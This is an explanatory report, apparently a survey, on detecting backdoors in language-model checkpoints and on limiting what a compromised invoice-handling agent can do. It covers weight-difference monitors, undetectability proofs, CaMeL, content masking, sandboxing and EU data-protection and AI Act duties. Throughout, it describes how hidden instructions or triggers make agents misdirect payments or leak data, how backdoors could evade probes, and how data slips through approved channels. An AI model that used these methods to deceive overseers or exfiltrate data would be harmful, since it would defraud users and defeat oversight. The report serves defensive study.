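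The signal in these models was unusually strong. Even the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and Anthropic warned that its method of planting the backdoor might have created the signal. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tested similar probes on a model that other researchers had poisoned during reinforcement learning. The probes could not fully separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. A method that looks for the largest differences among activations succeeded with 313 triggered prompts but failed with ten.

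*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined activations in more detail, using sparse autoencoders to break them down into many separate features. The models it studied switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped it. The researchers already knew the triggers, so the experiment explains how such a backdoor works more than how to find an unknown one.

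A monitor trained to recognise harmful requests may also miss those that contain a trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that adding a trigger made harmful requests resemble harmless ones inside the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that if an attacker trains a backdoor to evade a known probe, the signal that the probe looks for may not appear.

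### Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning

If a checkpoint is a fine-tuned version of a public model, a tester can subtract the original weights from the new ones. Zhong and Raghunathan break this difference down into separate directions, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output, and $\sigma_i$ is the size of that change. The method monitors the 20 directions with the largest $\sigma_i$ in each of two weight matrices per layer. It records how closely activations normally align with each direction, then flags any input whose alignment falls outside the recorded range.

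Zhong and Raghunathan tested their detection method on models trained to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged at least 93% of triggered responses, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, it flagged 66.7%, although the study's summary gives a range of 93% to 100% for all nine. They suspect that the words in that trigger, "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the ordinary text used for calibration. The method did much better in a repeat test with different trigger words.

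Calibration may require a lot of data. If the method monitors $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm after calibration on about $n$ ordinary inputs is at most roughly $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 monitored directions, so this limit drops to 1% only after about 256,000 inputs. The actual rate may reach 1% sooner, but the wholesaler processes only a few hundred invoices a month.

These rates also describe alarms on individual inputs rather than judgments about whole models. To audit a model in advance, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular models and examined those with the most extreme readings. This revealed unexpected effects of fine-tuning, such as an emphasis on emoji in one model. They note that this method would not reveal a backdoor unless the conversations included the trigger.

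The wholesaler would also need the right original model for comparison. When the researchers applied their method to a model's weights without subtracting the original's, results ranged from perfect detection to near chance. Subtraction would also remove any backdoor already in the original, so the comparison could miss one planted during pretraining, like those studied by Hu and colleagues.

### Backdoors that produce tool calls

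In most of these tests, the backdoor made the model produce text. The exception is the weight comparison, which Boisvert and colleagues tried on tool-using agents, where it flagged nearly all harmless tasks.

The *Kerkoporta* backdoor would be a useful test case for the Microsoft scanner, and Bullwinkel and Severi worked on both studies. *Kerkoporta* measures the attack's success and the model's usefulness, but not whether a scanner can detect the backdoor. The fixed trigger and fixed command should suit the scanner. But the training did not count errors in the text containing the trigger, which was also true of the two models the scanner missed in *Localize-and-Detect*. The scanner might therefore recover fragments of the payload without finding the trigger.

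The scanner's final step would also have to change to recognise malicious tool calls. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked for the fixed sentence by measuring repeated text and for the insecure code with a code-analysis program. For tool calls, the scanner would have to offer the model suitable tools and examine the calls the model makes.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

Better scanners may find more backdoors, but there is a mathematical limit to what any scanner can guarantee. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns a classifier $\tilde{h}$ that seems normal, but keeps a secret key $bk$. With the key, it can slightly alter any application $x$ to reverse the decision:

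$$x' = \text{Activate}(x; bk), \qquad \tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test $D$ can distinguish $\tilde{h}$ from an honestly trained classifier $h$ noticeably better than by guessing:

$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde{h})=1] - \Pr[D(h)=1]\right| \approx 0$$

A test is "efficient" if the time it takes grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. A test that would take longer than the age of the universe is not efficient in this sense.

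Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results. The first covers any training procedure but assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs. It also requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and underlie much of modern cryptography. The attacker adds a digital signature check to the classifier. An input activates the backdoor only if it contains a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the key. Even a tester who can read the classifier's code cannot find an input that activates the backdoor, though they may notice the signature check.

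The second result is stronger because it holds even when the tester can see all the weights and the training data. It applies to one type of small network, in which the features are chosen at random and training adjusts only the final layer. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but chooses the "random" features so that they contain a hidden pattern. To find the pattern, the tester would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard. The study gives a similar construction for another simple network under a different assumption.

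If the cryptographic assumptions hold, these proofs rule out a general test for certifying that a classifier has no backdoor, but they do not show that every backdoor is undetectable. The stronger result does not cover large language models, whose training adjusts all their weights over many rounds, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether its backdoors would survive such training. They also think backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably not meet their strict definition of undetectability, because statistical methods can detect some of them. The Microsoft scanner's successes are therefore consistent with the proofs.

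The same study also shows that a backdoor can be made to survive attempts to remove it by further training. Any neural network can be rewritten so that it behaves identically but gradient descent, the usual training method, never changes it. The wholesaler's developers would probably notice such a model, because fine-tuning it on their invoices would have no effect.

### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

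Suppose a public hub scans 100,000 checkpoints, of which one in 1,000 has a backdoor. The scanner detects 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It will correctly flag 95 of the 100 backdoored checkpoints, but also 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged checkpoint has a backdoor is:

$$\Pr(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%$$

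The false alarm rate has a large effect on this result. The table keeps the other assumptions the same.

| False alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 20,979 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 48.7% |

Based on Microsoft's test of 13 clean models, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 21%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

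The chance that a flagged checkpoint has a backdoor also depends on where it came from. If one in 20 models from unknown uploaders had a backdoor, half of the same scanner's alarms on those models would be correct. If the chance is only 2%, a company choosing a single model may still have reason enough to pick another, but a hub that removed every flagged checkpoint would mostly remove harmless ones.

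The Microsoft scanner returns a candidate trigger, which makes its alarms more useful because a tester could check them. The tester could place the trigger text in a document, run the agent in a sandbox and see what it does. This could confirm some correct alarms, but failing to set off a backdoor would not show that the model has none.

With a 5% miss rate, a clean scan would lower the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 19,000. This assumes the scanner detects whatever backdoor the attacker chose equally well. If the attacker had designed the backdoor to evade this scanner, a clean result would be much less reassuring.

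### What signatures and records prove

A company can also check where a model came from and whether anyone has changed it, which protects against some attacks that a backdoor scanner would miss. Microsoft distinguishes behaviour trained into a model's weights from malicious code hidden in its files, which can run as soon as someone loads them. Malware scanners look for the hidden code but cannot recognise the trained behaviour.

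| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Someone with the publisher's key signed this exact file | Whether the file already contained a backdoor |
| Training-data record | Which data the developer reports using | Whether the record is complete and the data free of poison |
| Component inventory | Which models, packages and tools a system contains | How those components behave |

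A signature on the wholesaler's checkpoint would show that the file came from the uploader and had not changed since, but it would still be valid if the uploader had planted the backdoor. A publisher may also sign a malicious file without knowing it, as when LiteLLM's own release process signed a malicious package.

Training-data records can help a developer check whether a model was trained on a dataset later found to be poisoned, but they are less useful for discovering the poison. Souly and colleagues installed a backdoor with 250 documents, a tiny fraction of the corpus that would be easy to miss in any review.

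Even a complete and accurate training record would not rule out a backdoor. In the stronger construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker uses the data and training procedure that the client requested and tampers only with the random numbers. Cryptographic proofs can show that a developer carried out a computation correctly, but they would also have to cover how those numbers were generated. The client could supply the numbers, or several independent servers could generate them together. Such proofs take considerably more computation than the training itself, and they do not rule out a backdoor if the client also relies on the developer to choose the training method.

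An inventory is most useful after someone discovers a backdoor. The wholesaler could quickly find and disconnect every affected agent if it had recorded the exact version of its checkpoint and which systems used it. The inventory should also list models derived from the checkpoint, since the wholesaler's own fine-tuned version would have a different file signature but might still contain the same backdoor.

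## Limiting what a compromised agent can do

A model that passes a scan and has a valid signature might still act against the wholesaler. The wholesaler's developers can add controls to the software around the model that block harmful tool calls or limit their damage. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends treating the model as an "untrusted planner" whose proposals must pass explicit rules. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), such controls give guarantees only if the policy is explicit, the trusted components are clearly defined, and no action can bypass the checks.

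Instruction-hierarchy training cannot meet these conditions because it works inside the model, whereas a limit on the agent's actions applies whatever caused them.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in 2025. It extends the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted content, while a quarantined model reads that content and has no tools.

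Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits CaMeL's developers with finding a flaw in his design. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and hidden text in the notes could make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model would then send the document to the attacker without reading any hostile text.

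CaMeL adds a program that tracks data and checks actions. In the invoice agent, it would work in four steps:

1. The privileged model receives the clerk's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails or PDFs. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When a line needs information from an invoice, the quarantined model reads the PDF and returns the requested values.
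3. The interpreter tags each value with its origin and with who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call and its tags against a policy. It then runs the call, blocks it or asks the user.

For one invoice, the plan might look like this:

```
invoice = read_attachment(latest_email)
details = ask_quarantined_model("supplier and amount", invoice)
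record = look_up_supplier(details.supplier)
prepare_payment(record.account, details.amount)
```

A hidden request to pay a new account would fail because the program takes the account number from the supplier's record. The hidden text could still change the amount or the supplier's name, since both come from the PDF. The policy must handle those cases, for instance by sending any unusually large amount to the clerk.

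The look-up uses the supplier's name from the invoice, so the interpreter would tag the account number as partly derived from the invoice. A policy that rejected every value with that tag would block all payments, so the developers would need a more specific one, such as requiring the account number to match the company's record for that supplier.

### How CaMeL performs on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark simulates office work, Slack, banking and travel booking. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals, with injections planted in the results that tools return. Tool calls change the simulated environment, so researchers can check whether the agent completed the user's task, the attacker's goal, or both.

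*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) examines the two injections that CaMeL's developers recorded as successful in their evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment according to a document, a case the developers exclude from their threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

In an outside evaluation, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, using a language model to adapt the injections over six rounds. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it caused the largest drop in ordinary task completion on four of the five models. A filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. Rewording an injection does not change where the data came from, so it does not help against CaMeL if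 the policies are correct. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters because it generates programs that are longer than ordinary tool calls.

CaMeL's protection depends heavily on its policies. When *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL with policy checks switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer of its normal tasks. Two further attacks succeeded without the checks when the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner had written a loop that turned each instruction in the file into a tool call, which gave the file's author control of the agent.

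*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. The filter Llama Prompt Guard 2 detected none of 108 such attacks, compared with 34.9% of 935 ordinary injections. CaMeL with strict policies reduced the success rate of the false-data attacks from 49.1% to 0%. According to the study, however, complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a benchmark.

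#### Several agents with CaMeL

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked it to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden request to email the data to an outside address.

The first agent handled the database contents as data, as CaMeL requires. But then it pasted the summary into its instruction to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole instruction as a trusted request and sent the email too. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data separately and rejects any instruction that contains tool output.

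They also divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attack cases on each model and set-up. The table shows attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

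Peters-Gill and colleagues set no policies, so the improvement comes entirely from planning before reading. Their tests used different attacks from those in *The LLMbda Calculus*, so the results do not necessarily conflict with the 138 successful attacks reported there. A fixed plan stops an injection from adding an action, but false data can still change the recipient or amount in an action already planned. The zeros also warrant some caution because the researchers used the benchmark's own attacks without adapting them to the defence.

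On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for several agents, CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so it may shrink as models improve. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average. The researchers had to document the exact output format of every tool, because the planner writes its program before seeing any results.

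### If the planner has a backdoor

These tests did not include deliberately backdoored models, and Ma and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody has tampered with the model. Any claim about how CaMeL would behave with a backdoored planner is therefore an inference from its design.

If the trigger is in a supplier's PDF invoice, the planner never reads it, so the planner's backdoor stays dormant. The quarantined model does read it and could return a false amount if it runs on the same checkpoint. The interpreter would tag that amount as coming from the invoice and apply the same policy to it as to an amount altered by prompt injection.

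A trigger in the clerk's own request would reach the planner, which could then write a program that is harmful from the first line. CaMeL's main guarantee, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity, is that the agent follows a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information. That guarantee would not help here, because a harmful plan triggered by the clerk's request would satisfy it without any influence from outside text.

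The policy checks would still apply. Let $t$ be a tool, $a$ its arguments, $g(a)$ their tags and $S$ the policy. Whatever the model's weights $\theta$, the actions that run satisfy:

$$\text{Executed}(\theta) \subseteq \{(t,a) : S(t,a,g(a)) = \text{allow}\}$$

A backdoored planner can choose any actions the policy permits, in any order, so the damage it can do is limited to what those actions can cause.

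*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) supports this reasoning. It proposes a monitor outside the model that enforces a policy, and it makes no assumptions about how the model reasons. The guarantee that the policy is enforced therefore holds whatever the agent attempts, as long as the monitor is intact. It does not cover harm that the policy allows, or policies that let the agent change the monitor's rules.

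Policies written only for prompt injection may miss a fraudster's account number that a backdoored planner memorised in training and writes directly into the program. A rule that rejects only values from untrusted data would let the number through, because it did not come from an invoice, but requiring a match with the supplier's record would block it. The wholesaler should therefore treat any value that the planner supplies as untrusted unless it also appears in the clerk's request or the company's records.

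Who writes the policy also matters. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which an orchestrator generates both the plan and the policy, and separate components approve and enforce them. If the orchestrator ran on a backdoored model, it could write a policy that permits its harmful plan, and only the approver could block it.

Even a carefully written policy can allow harmful combinations of actions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks that shares its title with the survey of agent attacks, notes that side channels and chains of permitted data flows remain possible under CaMeL. For example, a planner allowed to email suppliers about their invoices could send confidential prices to a fraudster who had registered as a supplier.

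An existing backdoor might also fail under CaMeL because the planner writes a program instead of an ordinary tool call. The backdoor that Syros and colleagues trained for Claude Code worked less often in Codex, where shell commands have a different format. But an attacker who expected victims to use CaMeL could train a backdoor for its format.

### Untrusted Content Masking

CaMeL's planner has to work without seeing any results, which is difficult on the web, where an agent often needs to see a page before it knows what to click. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, hide only part of the page. The page's owner labels every element whose content they cannot vouch for, such as reviews and comments. Software replaces these with placeholders, and the agent sees the rest of the page.

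If the agent needs information from a hidden element, it sends a question to a quarantined model. The model must answer with yes or no, a number, a date, or one of up to ten options the agent has listed. None of these can carry a sentence such as "log in again at this address", so the hidden text cannot give the agent new instructions, however skilfully an attacker words it.

#### What the guarantee depends on

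The guarantee requires correct labels on every untrusted element, a site owner who does not plant attacks, and a site without ordinary security bugs that let hidden text escape. Nikolić and colleagues point out that 3,000 domains receive half of all internet traffic, and that most belong to established organisations with strong reasons to be honest. They suggest using the method on a list of trusted sites. Such a list is needed because site owners themselves had placed most of the injections in Khodayari and Acharya's web crawl.

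A single missing label can remove most of masking's advantage over a warning in the prompt. The researchers strengthened 12 existing attacks and tried them against Claude Sonnet 4 on GitLab, a site for software projects. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time without a defence, 8% with the warning and 0% with masking. When the researchers left the element containing the attack unlabelled, the rate rose to 6%. With so few attacks, that is not meaningfully different from the 8% with the warning.

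Owners do not yet routinely provide such labels, so Nikolić and colleagues also had a language model infer them from the page's structure, with all the text removed. The model missed no groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, but their results imply that it missed about 7% on Booking.com and 10.5% on GitLab. Automatic labels may be useful, but they do not support a strict guarantee.

#### Usefulness and remaining attacks

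On 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, three models completed about as many tasks with masking as without. Masking raised the median cost per task by a factor of 1.05 to 1.84, depending on the model and the type of task. About 15% of tasks cost less with masking, perhaps because the agent had less clutter to look through.

The agents also solved most of 41 types of GitLab task. They declared four types unsolvable because those needed free text from a hidden element, such as a contributor's email address. When the quarantined model could return free text with the user's approval, the agents did as well as without masking. For those answers, security depended on the user noticing anything malicious.

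Hidden text can also produce a false answer of a permitted type. In one example, a user asks the agent to invite someone to a project called "dotfiles". The agent asks the quarantined model whether each hidden project name is "dotfiles" and accepts the first "yes". If an attacker's project name tricks the quarantined model into answering "yes", the agent invites the person to the wrong project. The researchers found this attack by assuming that an attacker could dictate any answer of the permitted type, so the example shows that the attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it would work.

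Masking would also keep a planted trigger string from reaching a backdoored agent, as long as the string was in a labelled element. A trigger that was a number or date could in principle still get through as a permitted answer. Masking does not check the agent's actions, so it offers no protection if the user's request activates the backdoor.

### Credentials, sandboxes and network limits

More conventional controls, such as short-lived credentials, do not depend on separating instructions from data. The harness could request a key to the payment system that works for a single tool and expires after a few minutes, instead of keeping a permanent one. The Frontier Model Forum calls a similar approach adaptive least privilege, in which an agent receives a permission only when a task needs it and loses it immediately afterwards. It notes that this may make agents less convenient for recurring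 tasks, which are a main reason to use them.

Short-lived keys would limit what a thief could do after an incident like the LiteLLM attack, but they would not stop the agent itself from misusing a key that is still valid. A backdoor triggered by the clerk's request activates while the agent is working and has the key.

A sandbox limits which files, programs and connections the agent can reach. *SoK*, a survey of agent attacks, recommends read-only access to files, no unrestricted shell and no outgoing connections by default. Against the three *Kerkoporta* payloads, a sandbox without a network connection should stop the agent from leaking later commands or opening remote access. It would not protect the project's working files, because the agent needs permission to change them. The company would need a backup that the agent can't reach.

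The drawback is that the agent cannot download software or look things up unless someone opens a route. A capable model may also find a weakness in the sandbox. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that past failures do not make containment ineffective in principle. That is reasonable, but a company with a badly configured sandbox is still at risk.

Network limits provide some of the best evidence that an outside control can work against a backdoored model. Haryati and Zychlinski stopped their model's leak by allowing DNS lookups only for approved domains.

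A list of approved destinations works only if none of those destinations forwards data elsewhere. EchoLeak used an approved Microsoft service to reach the attacker's server. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers also stop agents from automatically opening any web address that is not already in a public index, because an address containing freshly stolen data would not be there. For search tools, Zhang and Pei suggest limiting how much data each request can carry and how random the text in its address can look.

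### Separating tools and checking their arguments

Zhang and Pei also propose that an agent should not be able to read private memory and send data to an arbitrary address in the same run without special permission. The Rule of Two has a similar aim. Because this separation depends on what the tools can do, it applies whether an injected instruction or a backdoor compromised the agent.

This is awkward for the invoice agent, which has to read an invoice before it can email the supplier about a mistake. The developers could have a separate program send the email from a fixed template, accepting only an invoice number and a reason from a short list. If the program accepted free text, the agent could leak private data through it. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that an agent that passes on free text can also pass on an attacker's instructions.

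Checking a tool call's arguments can catch harmful calls to permitted tools. In Back-Reveal, the model encodes the user's data as a long string of letters and digits and puts it in a web address. Zhang and Pei suggest flagging such strings, along with any argument derived from private memory, even if the request looks like a normal search. They have not tested these proposals, and an attacker could train the model to hide the data in ordinary words instead.

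Format checks alone are weak against a backdoored model. The payloads that Syros and colleagues trained models to produce were valid tool calls, so they would pass a check for missing or badly formed arguments. The invoice agent needs a check on meaning, such as whether the account number belongs to the supplier. Ordinary software can do this by comparing two numbers, without a model. However, someone must write such a rule for each important tool and keep it up to date.

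### Human approval

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that people confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also warns that users may click through confirmation requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight. When many agents work in parallel, reviewing each output becomes impractical.

Willison makes a similar point about CaMeL, which may ask the user when its policies don't settle whether an action is allowed. People who face constant requests may start approving everything. He adds that even experts make mistakes when tired, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. These warnings are sensible, but neither source measures how quickly users' decisions get worse as requests increase.

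The number of requests depends on which actions the agent must ask about. If the invoice agent made five tool calls for each of fourteen invoices a day, asking the clerk about every call would produce 70 requests. Asking only about unusual payments might produce two or three, and the clerk could give each one proper attention.

Harmful actions can also look routine. In both *Kerkoporta* and Back-Reveal, the user can get a normal answer while the attack runs. A person who approves the agent's summary would have no reason to object. Syros and colleagues excluded human intervention from their study, so they did not test whether someone looking at the actual command would have stopped it.

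The approval screen should therefore show the tool call itself, written out by the harness, rather than the model's description of it. *SoK*, a survey of agent attacks, suggests asking the model to explain the consequences of an important action before taking it. This may help a model without a backdoor catch a mistake, but a backdoored model could write a convincing justification for a harmful action.

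The invoice agent's clerk needs similar information. A list of familiar supplier names and amounts looks normal even if one account number is wrong. If the screen also showed that the number differed from the one used last month, the clerk would have a specific change to check.

### The defences applied to the invoice agent

The table compares the defences against three kinds of failure. Most entries are inferred from how each defence works. In the two backdoor columns, the main test results come from Chen and colleagues on training and from Haryati and Zychlinski on approved domains.

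| Defence | Injection into a sound model | Backdoor triggered by outside content | Backdoor triggered by ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-hierarchy training | Reduces takeovers | Often fails | Little or no protection |
| CaMeL with policies | Strong if the policies are right | Hides the trigger from the planner; policies limit false data | Only the policies protect |
| Untrusted Content Masking | Strong where labels are correct | Hides most triggers in labelled elements | No protection |
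| Short-lived credentials | Limit later misuse | Limit later misuse | Limit later misuse |
| Sandbox and approved destinations | Limit damage and leaks | Limit damage and leaks | Limit damage and leaks |
| Separation of private data from outbound tools | Blocks direct leaks | Blocks direct leaks | Blocks direct leaks |
| Checks on tool-call arguments | Block what the rules cover | Block what the rules cover | Block what the rules cover |
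| Human approval | Catches errors that the screen reveals | The same, if the screen does not rely on the model | The same, if the screen does not rely on the model |

The wholesaler could get much of this protection without adopting CaMeL. It could give the agent read-only access to supplier records and have a person confirm any change of bank details by calling the supplier on a known number. The payment tool could reject payments to any account that does not match the record, and refer a payment to the clerk if its amount does not match a purchase order. Outgoing mail could use templates and go only to addresses on file. The search tool could send queries to one search provider and open no other web addresses.

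Under these rules, the payment tool would reject a payment to a new account even if the model obeyed a hidden request to make it. It would also reject the payment if a trigger in an invoice activated a backdoor, or if the clerk's own request activated one and the agent tried to pay an account memorised in training. These checks don't require knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

The agent could still do harm without breaking the rules. It might prepare the same payment twice, pay a real supplier for goods that never arrived, or hold back a genuine invoice until the supplier complained. The developers could add checks for duplicate invoice numbers and missing delivery notes, but such checks cover only the kinds of harm that someone has thought of.

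## What security and data-protection rules require

If the wholesaler's checks miss something and data leaves the company, several laws determine whom it must tell and how quickly. Some also require precautions beforehand. Few mention agents or prompt injection, and most apply because of the data an agent handles or the software someone sells. Many duties written for AI are not yet in force.

Suppose the wholesaler's accounts office is in Ireland, so EU law applies. The table shows the legal position in December 2026. A provider supplies an AI system or model, and a deployer uses a system in its own operations.

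| Rule | Who owes the duty | What sets it off | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 5 and 32 (security) | Controller; processor under Article 32 | Processing personal data | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 28 (contracts) | Controller and processor | Having another party process the data | Yes |
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 (breach notices) | Controller; the processor must tell the controller | A personal data breach | Yes |
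| AI Act, Articles 15 and 26 | Providers (15) and deployers (26) | Supplying or using a high-risk system | No: from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | Not in practice: same dates |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the largest general-purpose models | Supplying such a model in the EU | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers | An exploited vulnerability or severe incident | Yes, since 11 September 2026 |
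| Cyber Resilience Act, product security | Mainly manufacturers | Selling a covered product in the EU | No: from 11 December 2027 |
| HIPAA Security Rule (US) | Health plans, most health providers, their contractors | Handling electronic health records | Yes |
| SEC incident disclosure (US) | Companies that report to the SEC | Deciding that an incident is material | Yes |
| FTC Act, Section 5 (US) | Most businesses | Unfair or deceptive practices | Yes |

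### The GDPR before a breach

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people. The controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. The wholesaler is the controller of the personal data in its employees' expense claims and of the data about named contacts at its suppliers. A sole trader's bank account number is usually personal data, but a large supplier's is not.

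Article 5 requires appropriate security and requires the controller to be able to show that it complied. It also limits personal data to what the purpose requires. An agent that only processes supplier invoices has no obvious need to read expense claims, so the data-protection rule and least privilege both support denying it access to them.

Under Article 32 of the GDPR, security must suit the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. The article mentions encryption and regular testing but prescribes no particular design, so it does not ban a model checkpoint from an unknown source or require a prompt-injection defence like CaMeL. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency (C-340/21), the EU's Court of Justice held that unauthorised access alone does not show that security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove its measures were appropriate.

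The wholesaler could point to read-only database access and a list of approved destinations. It would have a weaker case if it argued only that it did not know about the backdoor, since researchers have published work on the risk.

Article 28 applies when a company sends its invoices to a model run by a provider. The provider is normally a processor, and the contract must require it to follow the controller's documented instructions, maintain adequate security and help with breaches. The person who uploaded the checkpoint the wholesaler uses is not a processor, because the model runs on the wholesaler's own servers and the uploader is not supposed to receive any data. Running the model locally keeps the data away from one outside company, but then nobody has a contractual duty to warn the wholesaler about a flaw.

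### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act places its strictest security duties on high-risk systems. Under the definitions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, even if the system is only for its own use. The wholesaler would probably be both the provider and the deployer of its agent.

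The Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. It does not list preparing supplier payments, so the invoice agent would fall outside the high-risk rules unless the company gave it a listed task.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against these attacks:

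- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data;
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training;
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err;
- attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

A backdoor in a checkpoint that a company fine-tunes fits the second category well. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but planted instructions are an attempt to alter the system's outputs and plausibly count as adversarial inputs. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a new Article 42(3), under which a system counts as meeting these cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act.

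The amended Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its model. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. A company could hardly sign such an agreement with an uploader known only by an account name, so this rule may discourage the use of anonymous checkpoints in high-risk systems.

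Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed Articles 15 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems tied to regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. The text does not settle whether replacing a backdoored model with a clean one counts as a significant design change.

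The start date for incident reporting is less clear. Article 73 is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them are not yet in force. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting. Once the duty applies, reports will be due within two to 15 days, depending on the incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

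A serious incident includes serious harm to property and a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A leak of personal data could be such a breach. Reports normally go to a national authority, but the EU assigned its AI Office to receive them for most high-risk systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

Like other providers and deployers of AI systems, the wholesaler must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, although the Omnibus no longer requires it to ensure a sufficient level. Teaching the clerk how a hidden instruction can change a payment would be a sensible way to comply.

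The duties for general-purpose models have a separate timetable and began on 2 August 2025, according to the original dates reproduced in Springflod's *Article 113 Entry into force and application*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the Omnibus did not suspend these duties. For models with "systemic risk", Article 55 requires adversarial testing, reports of serious incidents to the AI Office, and adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

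The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each training token. A 9-billion-parameter model, the largest size in the *Kerkoporta* study, would reach the threshold only after about 185 trillion tokens:

$$\frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 9 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.85 \times 10^{14}$$

Small checkpoints like those in most of the backdoor studies therefore fall far below the threshold for the presumption. Article 55 covers the developers best able to protect their training, but it usually does not cover the models that third parties can most easily modify and republish.

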